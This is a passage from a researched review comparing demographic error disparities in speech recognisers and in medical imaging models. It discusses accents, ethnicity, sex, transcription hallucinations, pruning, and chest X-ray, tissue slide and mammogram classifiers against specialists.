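Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The gap appears even in Wav2Vec2-large, which has no language model, so a language model's learned bias toward standard English cannot be the only cause. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, also found disparities between groups in two models that transcribe sounds instead of words. However, they used software to convert spelling into sounds for their reference transcripts, so some of the "errors"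 may be correct transcriptions of a dialect's pronunciation.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders do not amplify racial bias. Their ethnicity ratios support this, ranging from 2.28 to 3.68 for the five systems with such decoders and from 3.13 to 4.04 for the three Whisper models. But the best-served group differs between systems. Whisper served Asian speakers best, while Qwen3-ASR served white speakers best. Comparing only Black and white speakers gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper and 1.3 to 3.7 for the systems with language-model decoders, which looks like a clear widening of the gap between those two groups.

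### Two tests of Whisper that disagree

That second comparison depends on Whisper's error rates for white speakers, which are suspiciously high. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced Fair-Speech in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* and tested Whisper-small on it. They measured a WER of 4.5% for white speakers, compared with 10.5% in the later study, but the two studies agree to within 0.4 points for Asian speakers.

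Long recordings probably explain why the two sets of Whisper-small results differ, though neither study checked this. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute, so a test that used only the first 30 seconds would count all the remaining words as errors. A later study kept only recordings of 0.5 to 30 seconds. Of the 54 it excluded, 27 were from white speakers, 16 from Native American speakers and none from Asian speakers. The two sets of results also differ most for white and Native American speakers, by 6.0 and 4.4 points.

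If it is right, Whisper-large-v3 has not nearly closed the gap between Black and white speakers, as Ginjala and colleagues believe. Veliche and colleagues found that the earlier Whisper-large-v2 had error rates of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers, a ratio of 2.4. That ratio is within the range for language-model decoders, so the evidence does not clearly show the gap widening or narrowing. The age results also conflict. In the later study, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rates of any age group with the two larger Whisper models, but Veliche and colleagues found that they had the lowest with both versions they tested.

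Ginjala and colleagues write that all Fair-Speech speakers read the same sentences, and infer that vocabulary cannot explain differences between groups. But according to both Veliche and colleagues and Meta, which released the collection, speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song. Some groups may therefore have used names or phrases that are harder to transcribe. Herron and colleagues partly ease this concern, having found little difference between groups in the share of words outside a standard English dictionary. When they compared only speakers who were alike in every other recorded attribute, the overall differences by age and sex disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than average.

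Veliche and colleagues also tested a narrow model, a Meta recogniser with about 290 million parameters and no large language model. Meta trained it on more than 2 million hours of social media videos, mostly transcribed by other models. Its WER was 4.9% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers. A smaller Meta model, trained only on the 29,800 hours that people had transcribed, had WERs of 14.2% and 6.3%. On the same recordings, the specialist model with enough suitable data made about half as many errors for Black speakers as Whisper-large-v2, which is five times its size.

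The near-equality in that result needs careful interpretation, because a regression that accounted for differences between individual speakers estimated the larger Meta model's error rate for Black speakers at about twice the rate for white speakers. Social media videos may also resemble phone-recorded commands more closely than Whisper's training data does.

Short commands contain little dialect grammar, so Fair-Speech tests whether a strong prior overwrites it less well than conversation would. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five recognisers on conversational African American English. Whisper tiny.en had a WER of 28.5%, two versions of Wav2Vec2 had 42.1% and 47.9%, and two versions of Kaldi, an older type of system, had 55.3% and 56.4%. The Whisper model was the smallest of the five, so broad training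 data probably mattered more than size. None of the five used a large language model as its decoder, so the results don't show whether a strong prior overwrites dialect grammar.

### Accents, audio compression and model size

A stronger language prior seems to reduce error disparities between accents. US and Indian English have the most recordings of any accents in Common Voice, with 1,193 and 511 respectively. The gap between their error rates is 8.8 percentage points for Wav2Vec2-large and 1.3 to 3.6 points for the five language-model decoders. The ratios between the two error rates are also lower for the decoders, at 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.5 for Wav2Vec2-large and the two smaller Whisper models.

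Whisper-large-v3 is the exception, with a WER of 19.0% on Indian-accented speech, worse than the 17.6% of Whisper-small, which has about a sixth as many parameters. It got fewer spoken words wrong than Whisper-small but inserted far more words that nobody had said. It made 495 insertions against 5,154 spoken words, a rate of 9.62%, compared with 3.22% for Whisper-small and 1.53% for Whisper-medium. Of the 495 insertions, 43% came from loops, in which the model repeated a phrase such as "the 1st day of the". Another 48% were function words such as "of", and 9% were invented content. Without insertions, its WER would have been about 9%, the lowest of the three Whisper models.

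The 511 recordings do not establish that Whisper-large-v3 is worse on average than Whisper-small for Indian speakers. The 95% interval for Whisper-large-v3's WER runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, which contains Whisper-small's entire interval of 15.9% to 19.5%. The larger model's interval is wide because long loops in the transcripts of a few recordings account for much of its error. These loops are still real errors that a user would notice.

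Ginjala and colleagues attribute more of the accent gap to audio compression than to the size of the language model. Among three systems of roughly 2 billion parameters, the accent ratio rose with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR to 2.00 for Canary-Qwen and 3.30 for Granite. They suggest that heavy compression discards fine phonetic detail needed to recognize accented speech. Yet Qwen3-ASR-0.6B compresses audio as little as the larger Qwen3-ASR model and has a ratio of 2.72, worse than Canary-Qwen's.

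The ratios here also depend on which groups are compared. Granite-2B's ratio of 3.30 comes largely from its very low error rate on 99 Canadian recordings. Between Indian and US accents, the two largest groups, its ratio is 1.24, lower than the 1.35 of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and Granite-8B has the lowest ratio of all nine models at 1.21. The supposed effect of compression on accent fairness therefore disappears in this comparison. For ethnicity, the heavily compressed Granite models had the lowest ratios of the five.

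In all three model families, larger models had lower error rates for Black speakers and lower ethnicity ratios. The accent ratio fell with size for Qwen3-ASR but rose for Granite, and it rose sharply for the largest Whisper model because its output got stuck in loops.

Comparing nine models from several developers cannot isolate the effect of a decoder or of compression, because the models also differ in training data, encoder and size. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data. Their margins of error are also too narrow, because they resampled recordings instead of speakers. Herron and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group, but Fair-Speech has only 17 Middle Eastern speakers and 22 Pacific Islanders.

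A better test changes one part at a time. *WaxalNet* (2026) did this for 19 African languages, attaching either a simple letter-by-letter decoder or a language-model decoder to the same pretrained encoder. The language-model decoder had a lower WER in 18 of the 19 languages, but it was about five times larger and much slower on an ordinary processor. This is good evidence that the decoder itself reduces errors, even in languages that are rare in written text. The comparison is between languages, so it does not show whether gaps between speakers of the same language shrink.

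### Noise, silence and missing sound

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings with background noise, echo, inserted silence and blanked-out sections, each at three strengths. Blanking out 30% of the sound shrank the ethnicity ratio for every model, which can happen even if the gap between groups stays the same. For example, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall WER on Fair-Speech rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. If every group's rate had risen by the same 29 points, rates of 8.5% and 2.8% would have become about 38% and 32%, and the ratio would have dropped from 3.0 to 1.2.

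Moderate noise, by contrast, widened the gap between accents. With noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents fell slightly. Its accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96. A call centre that tests a recogniser on clean recordings could therefore underestimate the disparity on real calls.

Inserting silence into recordings had unpredictable effects on Whisper's errors. Adding silence equal to a quarter of the recording's length raised Whisper-small's accent ratio from 3.2 to 15, mainly because its error rate on African accents quadrupled, but that group had only 51 recordings. With more silence, the ratio returned almost to its original value. For Whisper-large-v3, the largest amount of silence reduced errors on Indian accents but raised the error rate on English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%.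 Which group's errors increase may depend on which recordings happen to trigger a loop.

The number of invented words varied widely between designs. With 30% of the sound blanked out, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words on Fair-Speech, 86% of them in loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, with almost no loops. Granite has a language-model decoder, but roughly half of its 7,689 to 10,187 insertions were repetitions. Ginjala and colleagues again attribute the differences to compression. The order of the models fits that explanation here, but the comparison is still between three product families, which may differ in other ways.

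### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper's decoder predicts each word from the audio and the text so far. During a long pause the audio carries almost no information, so the prediction depends largely on the text. The decoder can then produce a plausible sentence that nobody said, with each invented word making the next more likely. The same process can cause loops, in which the decoder repeats a phrase.

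In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for such inventions in Whisper's transcripts of AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Of 13,140 short segments, 187 (1.4%) contained invented text (Healthcare Brew, 2024). About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. In one example, a speaker hesitantly described a boy taking an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence and then added several more about a "terror knife" and people being killed (Koenecke, 2024).

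Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a frequent symptom of aphasia. Average WER would barely reflect this disparity, because an error in 1.4% of segments adds little to the average. Such an error can still put a false statement in a patient's record. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) have since called for audits that involve the affected community.

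Any text a system writes for a recording without speech is invented. WER cannot measure this error because the number of spoken words is zero, so researchers count how often a system writes anything. Whisper-large-v3 did so for 40.3% of such recordings in an experiment cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Replacing Whisper with a system built around a large language model may not solve this. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR, which had few insertions in the masking test, wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings. The two percentages come from different recordings, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

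Developers can reduce invented text without redesigning the whole model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut it by more than 80% on recordings without speech, without changing accuracy on speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents and removed them from finished transcripts, which lowered WER. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper tuned for word-for-word transcription, invented no harmful text on the AphasiaBank recordings that had caused problems, but it got stuck repeating text on 10 of them.

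A fix for one group may not work for another. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested recognisers on African-accented English. CrisperWhisper was one of only two systems with a WER above 60%, while most others had a WER of about 24% to 30%.

### When a smaller version costs one group more

Large recognisers are expensive to run, so providers that switch to them often compress them as well. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied pruning, which removes layers from a trained network. They connected Whisper's encoder to a Qwen language model through a projector and removed the encoder's top layers two at a time. At each step they retrained only the projector, using 100 hours of English from Common Voice, and measured errors on Fair-Speech.

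| Layers removed from Whisper-large | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the average but made the system worse for Black speakers, the only group whose errors rose significantly. An engineer who checked only the average would have approved the smaller model. Removing eight layers nearly doubled the gap, but the ratio was lower than at the start because every group's errors rose so much.

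The early increase for Black speakers is only 0.9 points, and part of it could be ordinary variation between training runs, because Kolluri and colleagues trained each version once. The steady growth of the gap is more convincing evidence of harm. The researchers did not find the same hidden damage on Common Voice or with smaller Whisper encoders. On Common Voice, errors rose visibly from the first cut, and the error ratio between Indian or South Asian accents and US accents barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39 after eight layers were cut. With the smaller encoders, the first cut also made the average clearly worse, so an engineer would have noticed.

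Kolluri and colleagues also adapted the language model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This helped every group, but some more than others. With no layers removed, it lowered the average WER from 21.6% to 17.7% but raised the ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' WER from 1.99 to 2.20. The training data did not especially emphasise Black speakers, so there was no particular reason to expect general tuning to favour them.

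### Men and women

Whether speech recognition models make more errors for men or for women depends on the recordings. On Common Voice, none of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested made more than 1.12 times as many errors for one sex as for the other. On Fair-Speech, every model made more errors for men, up to 2.4 times as many. The matched comparison by Herron and colleagues suggests that much of the Fair-Speech difference comes from which men and women were recorded.

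In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper-small on the harder LibriSpeech test set and measured a word error rate of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. They then fine-tuned the model on LibriSpeech training recordings, varying the share of women from none to all. Training on men alone almost closed the gap, with rates of 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men. With 70% women in the training data, the rates were 7.5% for women and 7.7% for men.

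Fine-tuning on similar recordings therefore closed this gap, but the right mix of speakers remains unclear. The gap fluctuated as the share of women rose, but the test had only 17 women and 16 men, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. Saha and colleagues likewise found no consistent direction in the gap across four collections. An organisation can't assume a replacement will favour either sex, so it needs to measure the difference on its own recordings.

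### Tuned models against broad ones

Tuning matters most where broad training has covered a group's speech least. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested models on Bambara, a language of Mali. A model with 114 million parameters trained only for Bambara had a WER of 48.3%, compared with 74.7% for a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters and 121% for Whisper-large-v3, which is also many times larger than the Bambara model. A WER of 48.3% is still too high for most uses.

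A fine-tuned broad model can be more accurate than one used as supplied. In *WaxalNet*, the best model that covered all 19 African languages without tuning had an average WER of 52.3%. After fine-tuning, a model with 300 million parameters averaged 36.2%, and one with a language-model decoder averaged 31.5%. Neither training on the other languages nor giving the model a few examples in its input replaced training on the language itself.

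The pattern also holds for English accents. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, the Sahara models, built for African speech, had a WER below 15%, about half that of most competitors. Larger systems with language-model decoders did only slightly better than smaller conventional ones on some subjects, and they did worse on conversation. GPT-4o had a WER above 60%.

Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work that also suggests training a model on recordings of speakers it recognizes poorly helps more than making it bigger. Children's higher error rates persisted in Whisper models of every size, while fine-tuning for under-represented Dutch speakers lowered those speakers' error rates.

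### General assistants asked to transcribe

The furthest step from a specialist model is to ask a general assistant to transcribe a recording. Elobaid did this with the four omnimodal models described earlier, using 120 recordings per language. On short Common Voice clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a WER of about 18% for English, 57% for Tamil and 64% for Telugu. The smaller open models had higher error rates on average, although Gemma 3n did slightly better than Gemini in Tamil, and Qwen 2.5 Omni did better in Spanish and Italian. Phi-4 Multimodal wrote so many wrong words in Telugu that its WER was 213%. On longer recordings in six languages, not including Tamil or Telugu, Gemini's WER was between 11% and 22%.

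Elobaid did not test a specialist model on these clips. For rough comparison, Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 11% and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 8% on the much larger set of English Common Voice clips that Ginjala and colleagues used. Different clips and punctuation rules could explain some of the gap between these rates and Gemini's 18%.

General assistants also make mistakes that a recogniser set to English would rarely make. Gemma 3n transcribed 19.2% of one set of English recordings in Russian. The speakers were reading from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, and the mention of Saint Petersburg triggered the switch because the model's prior about the subject outweighed the language of the speech. Speakers who often mention foreign places or names could plausibly encounter this error more than others, although Elobaid did not test that.

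Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result on a different task in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*. They asked nine audio language models spoken multiple-choice questions and found that the speaker's accent and gender had little effect on the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered 80% to 82% of English questions correctly in American, British and Indian accents. However, the voices were synthetic, and a model can choose the right answer after mishearing several words that a transcription service would have to get right.

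## X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides: specialists and foundation models compared

On chest X-rays, foundation models have not reliably narrowed the differences between patient groups that occur with specialist classifiers. The gaps were wider in some comparisons and similar in others, and the result for a single model can change from one hospital to the next. The clearest exception is tissue slides, where foundation models reduced the accuracy gap between Black and white patients. Most of the models in these studies are domain foundation models, and few researchers have compared them with a specialist classifier on the same patients.

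Many of the studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random image with a disease higher than a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, while other studies count errors at one threshold, and this difference explains part of the studies' disagreement.

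### Specialist and foundation model on the same X-rays

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared Google's CXR Foundation model with a specialist model on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset of chest X-rays. They used 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 Asian, Black and white patients, with about 60% of the X-rays for training. The specialist was a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, with all its layers tuned on the training images. Google had pretrained its model on ordinary pictures and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Because Google gave outsiders only the model's embeddings, the researchers trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on these fixed embeddings.

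All three were less accurate than the specialist, and their accuracy varied more between groups. The researchers set each model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They scored each group by sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) minus false-positive rate. For fluid around the lungs, the foundation-model classifiers scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than on average. For the "no finding" label, they scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The test set was balanced by race, age and disease rates, so those factors are unlikely to explain the differences.

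These percentages are relative to each model's own average, so the same gap looks larger in a less accurate model. But the foundation model's disparities in AUROC were also larger than the specialist's. A more important limit is that training adjusted every layer of the specialist to Stanford's X-rays but none of the foundation model's layers. The result therefore applies best to a hospital that has tens of thousands of labelled images and replaces a fully trained specialist with frozen features from a foundation model. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled images could not have trained such a specialist.

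In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (2023), Khan, Afzal and colleagues removed this handicap by fully fine-tuning every model on the same Stanford images. Their main comparison used two self-supervised pretraining methods, each applied once to ordinary photographs and once to chest X-rays. Pretraining on X-rays produced higher AUROC but larger gaps by sex and race than pretraining on photographs.

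The closest model to a specialist in that study was trained on the Stanford labels with no pretraining. Pretrained models were generally more accurate and performed more equally across groups. The exception was a model pretrained on X-rays by filling in hidden parts of each image, which had a wider race gap than the model with no pretraining.

Khan and colleagues suspect that the mix of patients in the pretraining data caused the gaps. CheXpert's patients are 78% white, 15% Asian and 7% Black. Models pretrained on X-rays tended to favour white and Asian patients, whereas those pretrained on photographs tended to favour Black patients. Fine-tuning on equal numbers from each racial group reduced the gaps without closing them. Adding CheXpert to a smaller collection of pretraining X-rays also helped slightly, raising AUROC from 80.0% to 81.4% and narrowing the sex gap from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage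 points and the race gap from 3.1 to 2.8.

A third comparison, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps between Black and white patients in both kinds of system. It used 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and measured how often each model gave the label "no finding" to patients who had a finding. The rate for Black patients was higher than the rate for white patients by 7.1 percentage points with a supervised specialist, 8.5 with the chest X-ray foundation model RAD-DINO, and 6.6 with Google's CXR Foundation. The 95% interval for the specialist's gap, 5.5 to 8.8 points, contains both of the other figures.

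Google's model therefore looked worse than a specialist on Stanford's patients and about the same on Boston's. The two studies also used different measures, so the hospital may not be the only reason for the difference. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a foundation model's disparity will be the same size at every site.

### Why cleaner labels shrink the gap

Researchers label large X-ray datasets from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time, and rarely have a doctor reread the hundreds of thousands of images. They usually extract the labels with a program that searches the reports for set phrases. Khosravi and colleagues instead used a large language model to extract labels from the same reports. The Black–white gap fell by about a fifth for each model, to 5.4 points for the specialist, 6.8 for RAD-DINO and 5.4 for Google's model. Gaps between the sexes fell by 26% on average,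 and gaps between age groups by 35% to 46%.

Better labels can help foundation models as well as specialists, because a classifier trained on a foundation model's frozen features still learns any bias in its labels. The phrase-searching program could introduce such bias here if it misses disease more often in one group's reports.

Wrong labels can also create a gap in measured error rates, even if the model's true error rates are the same for every group. Suppose that in two groups, A and B, a model classifies 20% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients as healthy. In group A, all the patients labelled sick are sick, so the measured underdiagnosis rate is 20%. In group B, 10 of every 100 patients labelled sick are actually healthy. The model classifies 8 of those 10 as healthy, along with 18 of the 90 who are sick, so the measured rate is 26%.

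Khosravi and colleagues think the new labels were probably more accurate and consistent, but their experiment does not separate better training from better scoring. That would require training one model on each set of labels and scoring both against new readings of the X-rays by radiologists. About four-fifths of the racial gap remained with the new labels. Some of that could still come from label errors, because a language model that reads a report perfectly will miss whatever the radiologist missed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker made a similar objection to the underdiagnosis rates that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured in specialist models.

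### A zero-shot model against radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a foundation model, CheXzero, with doctors. CheXzero started as CLIP and was trained further on MIMIC-CXR's X-rays and their reports, without disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it chooses between "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", as CLIP chooses between labels.

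On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero detected three conditions about as accurately as three board-certified radiologists, or more accurately, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women. On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly labelled women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others, and the rate was higher still for Black women.

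CheXzero had larger disparities than doctors, but these results don't show that a hospital would widen its disparities by replacing a specialist classifier with CheXzero, because the specialist may also have larger disparities than doctors. Some of the difference between CheXzero and doctors may come from how readily each reported a disease, which each radiologist decided individually and Yang and colleagues set for the model by a formula. They also report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶. Such values are hard to reconcile with a sample of 666 images and probably come from comparing many random resamples of it, so they are a poor measure of how certain the finding is.

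As a secondary check, Yang and colleagues ran a specialist model, a DenseNet classifier with almost the same AUROC as CheXzero for "no finding" on the Boston test images (0.84 against 0.85). On those images, CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups for every attribute and task they compared. The specialist generally had smaller gaps on four collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. Buyers outside the Boston hospital should give more weight to those four collections, because CheXzero was trained on that hospital's images and reports.

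The same study tested CheXzero on findings it was not trained to detect. Of 48 such findings in a Spanish collection, 31 had miss rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and 45 had miss rates that differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for a breathing tube in the neck and probably reflects a handful of patients in one of the age groups. Checking such findings group by group still requires labelled cases, which are scarce for rare findings.

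### Tissue slides, where the gap narrowed

Computer systems can also classify cancers from photographs of stained tissue. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that a study by Vaidya and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that foundation models narrowed the gap in accuracy between white and Black patients. They first trained models by standard methods on two public collections, in which most patients were white, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. These models were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients, by less than 4 percentage points when identifying breast cancer subtypes, 10.9 when identifying lung cancer subtypes and 16 when predicting a mutation that affects how brain tumours respond to treatment.

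Standard remedies, such as giving more weight to under-represented patients during training, barely reduced these gaps. Features from self-supervised foundation models reduced them more and also improved accuracy. In its statement, the hospital acknowledges that gaps remained and that some groups had few patients, but it does not say how large the remaining gaps were.

It is unclear why this worked on slides when similar changes did little on X-rays. One plausible reason is that the specialist chest X-ray models were stronger to begin with, because they were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled images. Labelled tissue slides are much scarcer, so a model trained on them may rely on details of staining or scanning that vary with the hospital and its patients. A foundation model trained on many more slides could rely on these details less. The study offers a related explanation,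 that the foundation models' richer description of tissue may make bias less likely, but no direct evidence supports either explanation.

### Mammograms from ten collections

The main mammography comparison, in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, 2025), included five foundation models but no specialist, so it can show only how foundation models differ from one another. It used simple classifiers trained on frozen features from each model. The five were MammoCLIP, a domain foundation model for mammograms; two models trained on other medical images; and the generalists CLIP and DINOv2. The mammograms came from ten collections, including ones from China, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

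The researchers scored diagnosis with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are correct. When they trained on all the collections together, MammoCLIP scored 0.65, DINOv2 0.57 and CLIP 0.56. When they trained and tested on the same collection, MammoCLIP scored 0.73 and DINOv2 0.62. Both scored 0.32 on collections the classifier had not seen.

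MammoCLIP therefore lost its advantage on patients from elsewhere. Its embeddings cluster tightly by collection, which suggests that they encode the source of an image as well as the condition of the breast. Because hospitals serve different populations, this could turn a difference between hospitals into a difference between ethnic groups.

In the pooled data, errors were uneven for patients with very fatty or very dense breasts, and for women under 40 or over 70. Each group made up only about a tenth of the images. Germani and colleagues tried a training method that gives more weight to whichever collection the classifier is doing worst on. It raised MammoCLIP's average score for grading breast density from 0.59 to 0.66 and halved the variation between collections, but it lowered the model's score for diagnosis from 0.65 to 0.57. A hospital can't assume that a remedy tested on one task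 will work on another, even with the same model and the same kind of image.

### Commercial assistants and the patient's stated race

General multimodal models differ most from specialist medical systems. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published teaching cases. Each case had eight versions, which differed only in the patient's race and sex as stated in the written history. Given the images, GPT-5 named the correct diagnosis in 48% to 51% of cases and the other two models in 24% to 29%. Given a radiologist's written description of the images instead, GPT-5 was correct in more than 80%.

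Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased by race and sex, but their figures do not support this well. They found 10 statistically significant differences in 216 comparisons between racial groups, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11. They also found four significant differences between the sexes in what amounts to 72 comparisons, where chance would produce about 3.6. Because chance could explain these differences, the absence of significant differences when they asked the models to reason step by step is weak evidence that such prompts reduce bias.

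The experiment tests whether a word in the patient's history changes the diagnosis. It can't show whether these models read X-rays less accurately for Black patients than for white patients, because every version of a case used the same images. It also didn't compare the models with a specialist. For a hospital thinking of replacing its X-ray classifier with a commercial assistant, these 2025 models' low accuracy on images was a more immediate problem than any difference by race.

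### Ranking errors and threshold errors

A model can disadvantage a group in two ways. It may be worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in that group, which lowers the group's AUROC. Or it may rank patients equally well in every group but give one group higher scores overall, so that a shared threshold produces different error rates, as with face matchers. Fixing the first problem requires a better model, but changing the threshold may be enough to fix the second.

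Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which of the two occurs on chest X-rays. They used nine public encoders, the parts of models that turn images into embeddings. Six were generalists, and three were trained on medical images, including a DenseNet-121 trained on labelled X-rays. They trained a classifier for each of 13 findings on each encoder's frozen features, 117 classifiers in all, and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients.

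Within the Boston and Stanford collections, none of the 117 classifiers had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median Boston classifier, the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates differed by 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. Chance would produce a difference of about 4.

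Some groups with fewer false alarms also had more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false-positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but the classifiers detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. The differences in detection were not statistically significant within either hospital, perhaps because far fewer X-rays show a given disease than lack it. Yang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in CheXzero, which had a lower false-positive rate in the groups whose disease it missed more often.

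The choice of encoder hardly affected the racial gap in false alarms. Averaged within hospitals, the median gap was 9.2 percentage points for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders that the researchers pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and 9.3 for an untrained network with random weights. Pretraining therefore can't be the main source of this gap. The remaining possible sources are the patients, the labels and the single threshold, which all the classifiers shared.

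This helps explain why Khosravi and colleagues, who counted errors at a threshold, found similar racial gaps in a specialist model and in foundation models. It also casts doubt on small differences in AUROC. Khan and colleagues reported race gaps of about 3 percentage points on Stanford's images, and Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would typically produce a gap of that size for a single finding. Averaging over 14 labels makes Khan and colleagues' figures steadier, but a change from 3.1 to 2.8 points is still too small to rely on.

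The results do not overturn Glocker and colleagues' finding that Google's model had larger disparities in AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test that model, and they used even their DenseNet as a frozen encoder, so they had no specialist trained end to end. A non-significant difference also does not prove equality. In Boston, a racial difference in AUROC generally had to exceed about 8 points to be significant, and the median observed difference was 6.

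Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a racial difference in AUROC that doesn't exist within either hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the patients, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant difference, because the racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions. If a vendor reports a single disparity figure for a multi-site test, it may therefore reflect a difference between sites.

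A hospital that finds a racial gap after switching models should check the threshold before paying for retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test new thresholds, but they cite work by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each type of X-ray view. One advantage of this approach is that it does not require data on patients' race.

### What adaptation changes

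How a hospital adapts a foundation model affects accuracy more predictably than it affects disparities. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 foundation models on 17 medical image collections, both for classification and for outlining organs or lesions. Vision-language models balanced accuracy and equality much better after light tuning on labelled images than when used zero-shot. This is a reason for a hospital to keep its labelled data when it replaces its specialist system.

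More thorough tuning can still widen the gap between groups while improving results for each. Jin and colleagues compared LoRA, the tuning method described earlier, with classifiers trained on frozen features, using three collections of chest X-rays, skin lesions and eye images. LoRA raised average AUROC from 75.5% to 83.3% for women and from 76.0% to 81.3% for men. The gap went from 0.5 percentage points in favor of men to 2.0 in favor of women.

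Whether a model was more accurate for women or men depended largely on the dataset. Across various models, accuracy was higher for women on MIMIC-CXR and a set of Brazilian eye photographs, and higher for men on two other sets of eye images. This supports the conclusion from the Boston and Stanford comparisons that much of a measured disparity comes from the patients and labels in the test.

Replacing a domain foundation model with a generalist also reduces accuracy. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues scored the detection of enlarged hearts by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true cases above the others. After tuning on younger patients, the domain model EVA-X reached 0.67, while the best score for the generalist DINOv3 was 0.43.

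### Demographic information inside the model

A common fear is that foundation models cause disparities because they can identify a patient's race or sex. Glocker and colleagues found that the main patterns of variation in the features of Google's model differed significantly between demographic groups in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 4 of 12 for the specialist model. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's features that could identify women with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three radiologists could judge sex fairly well from the same X-rays but did little better than guessing on race. However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had received no practice.

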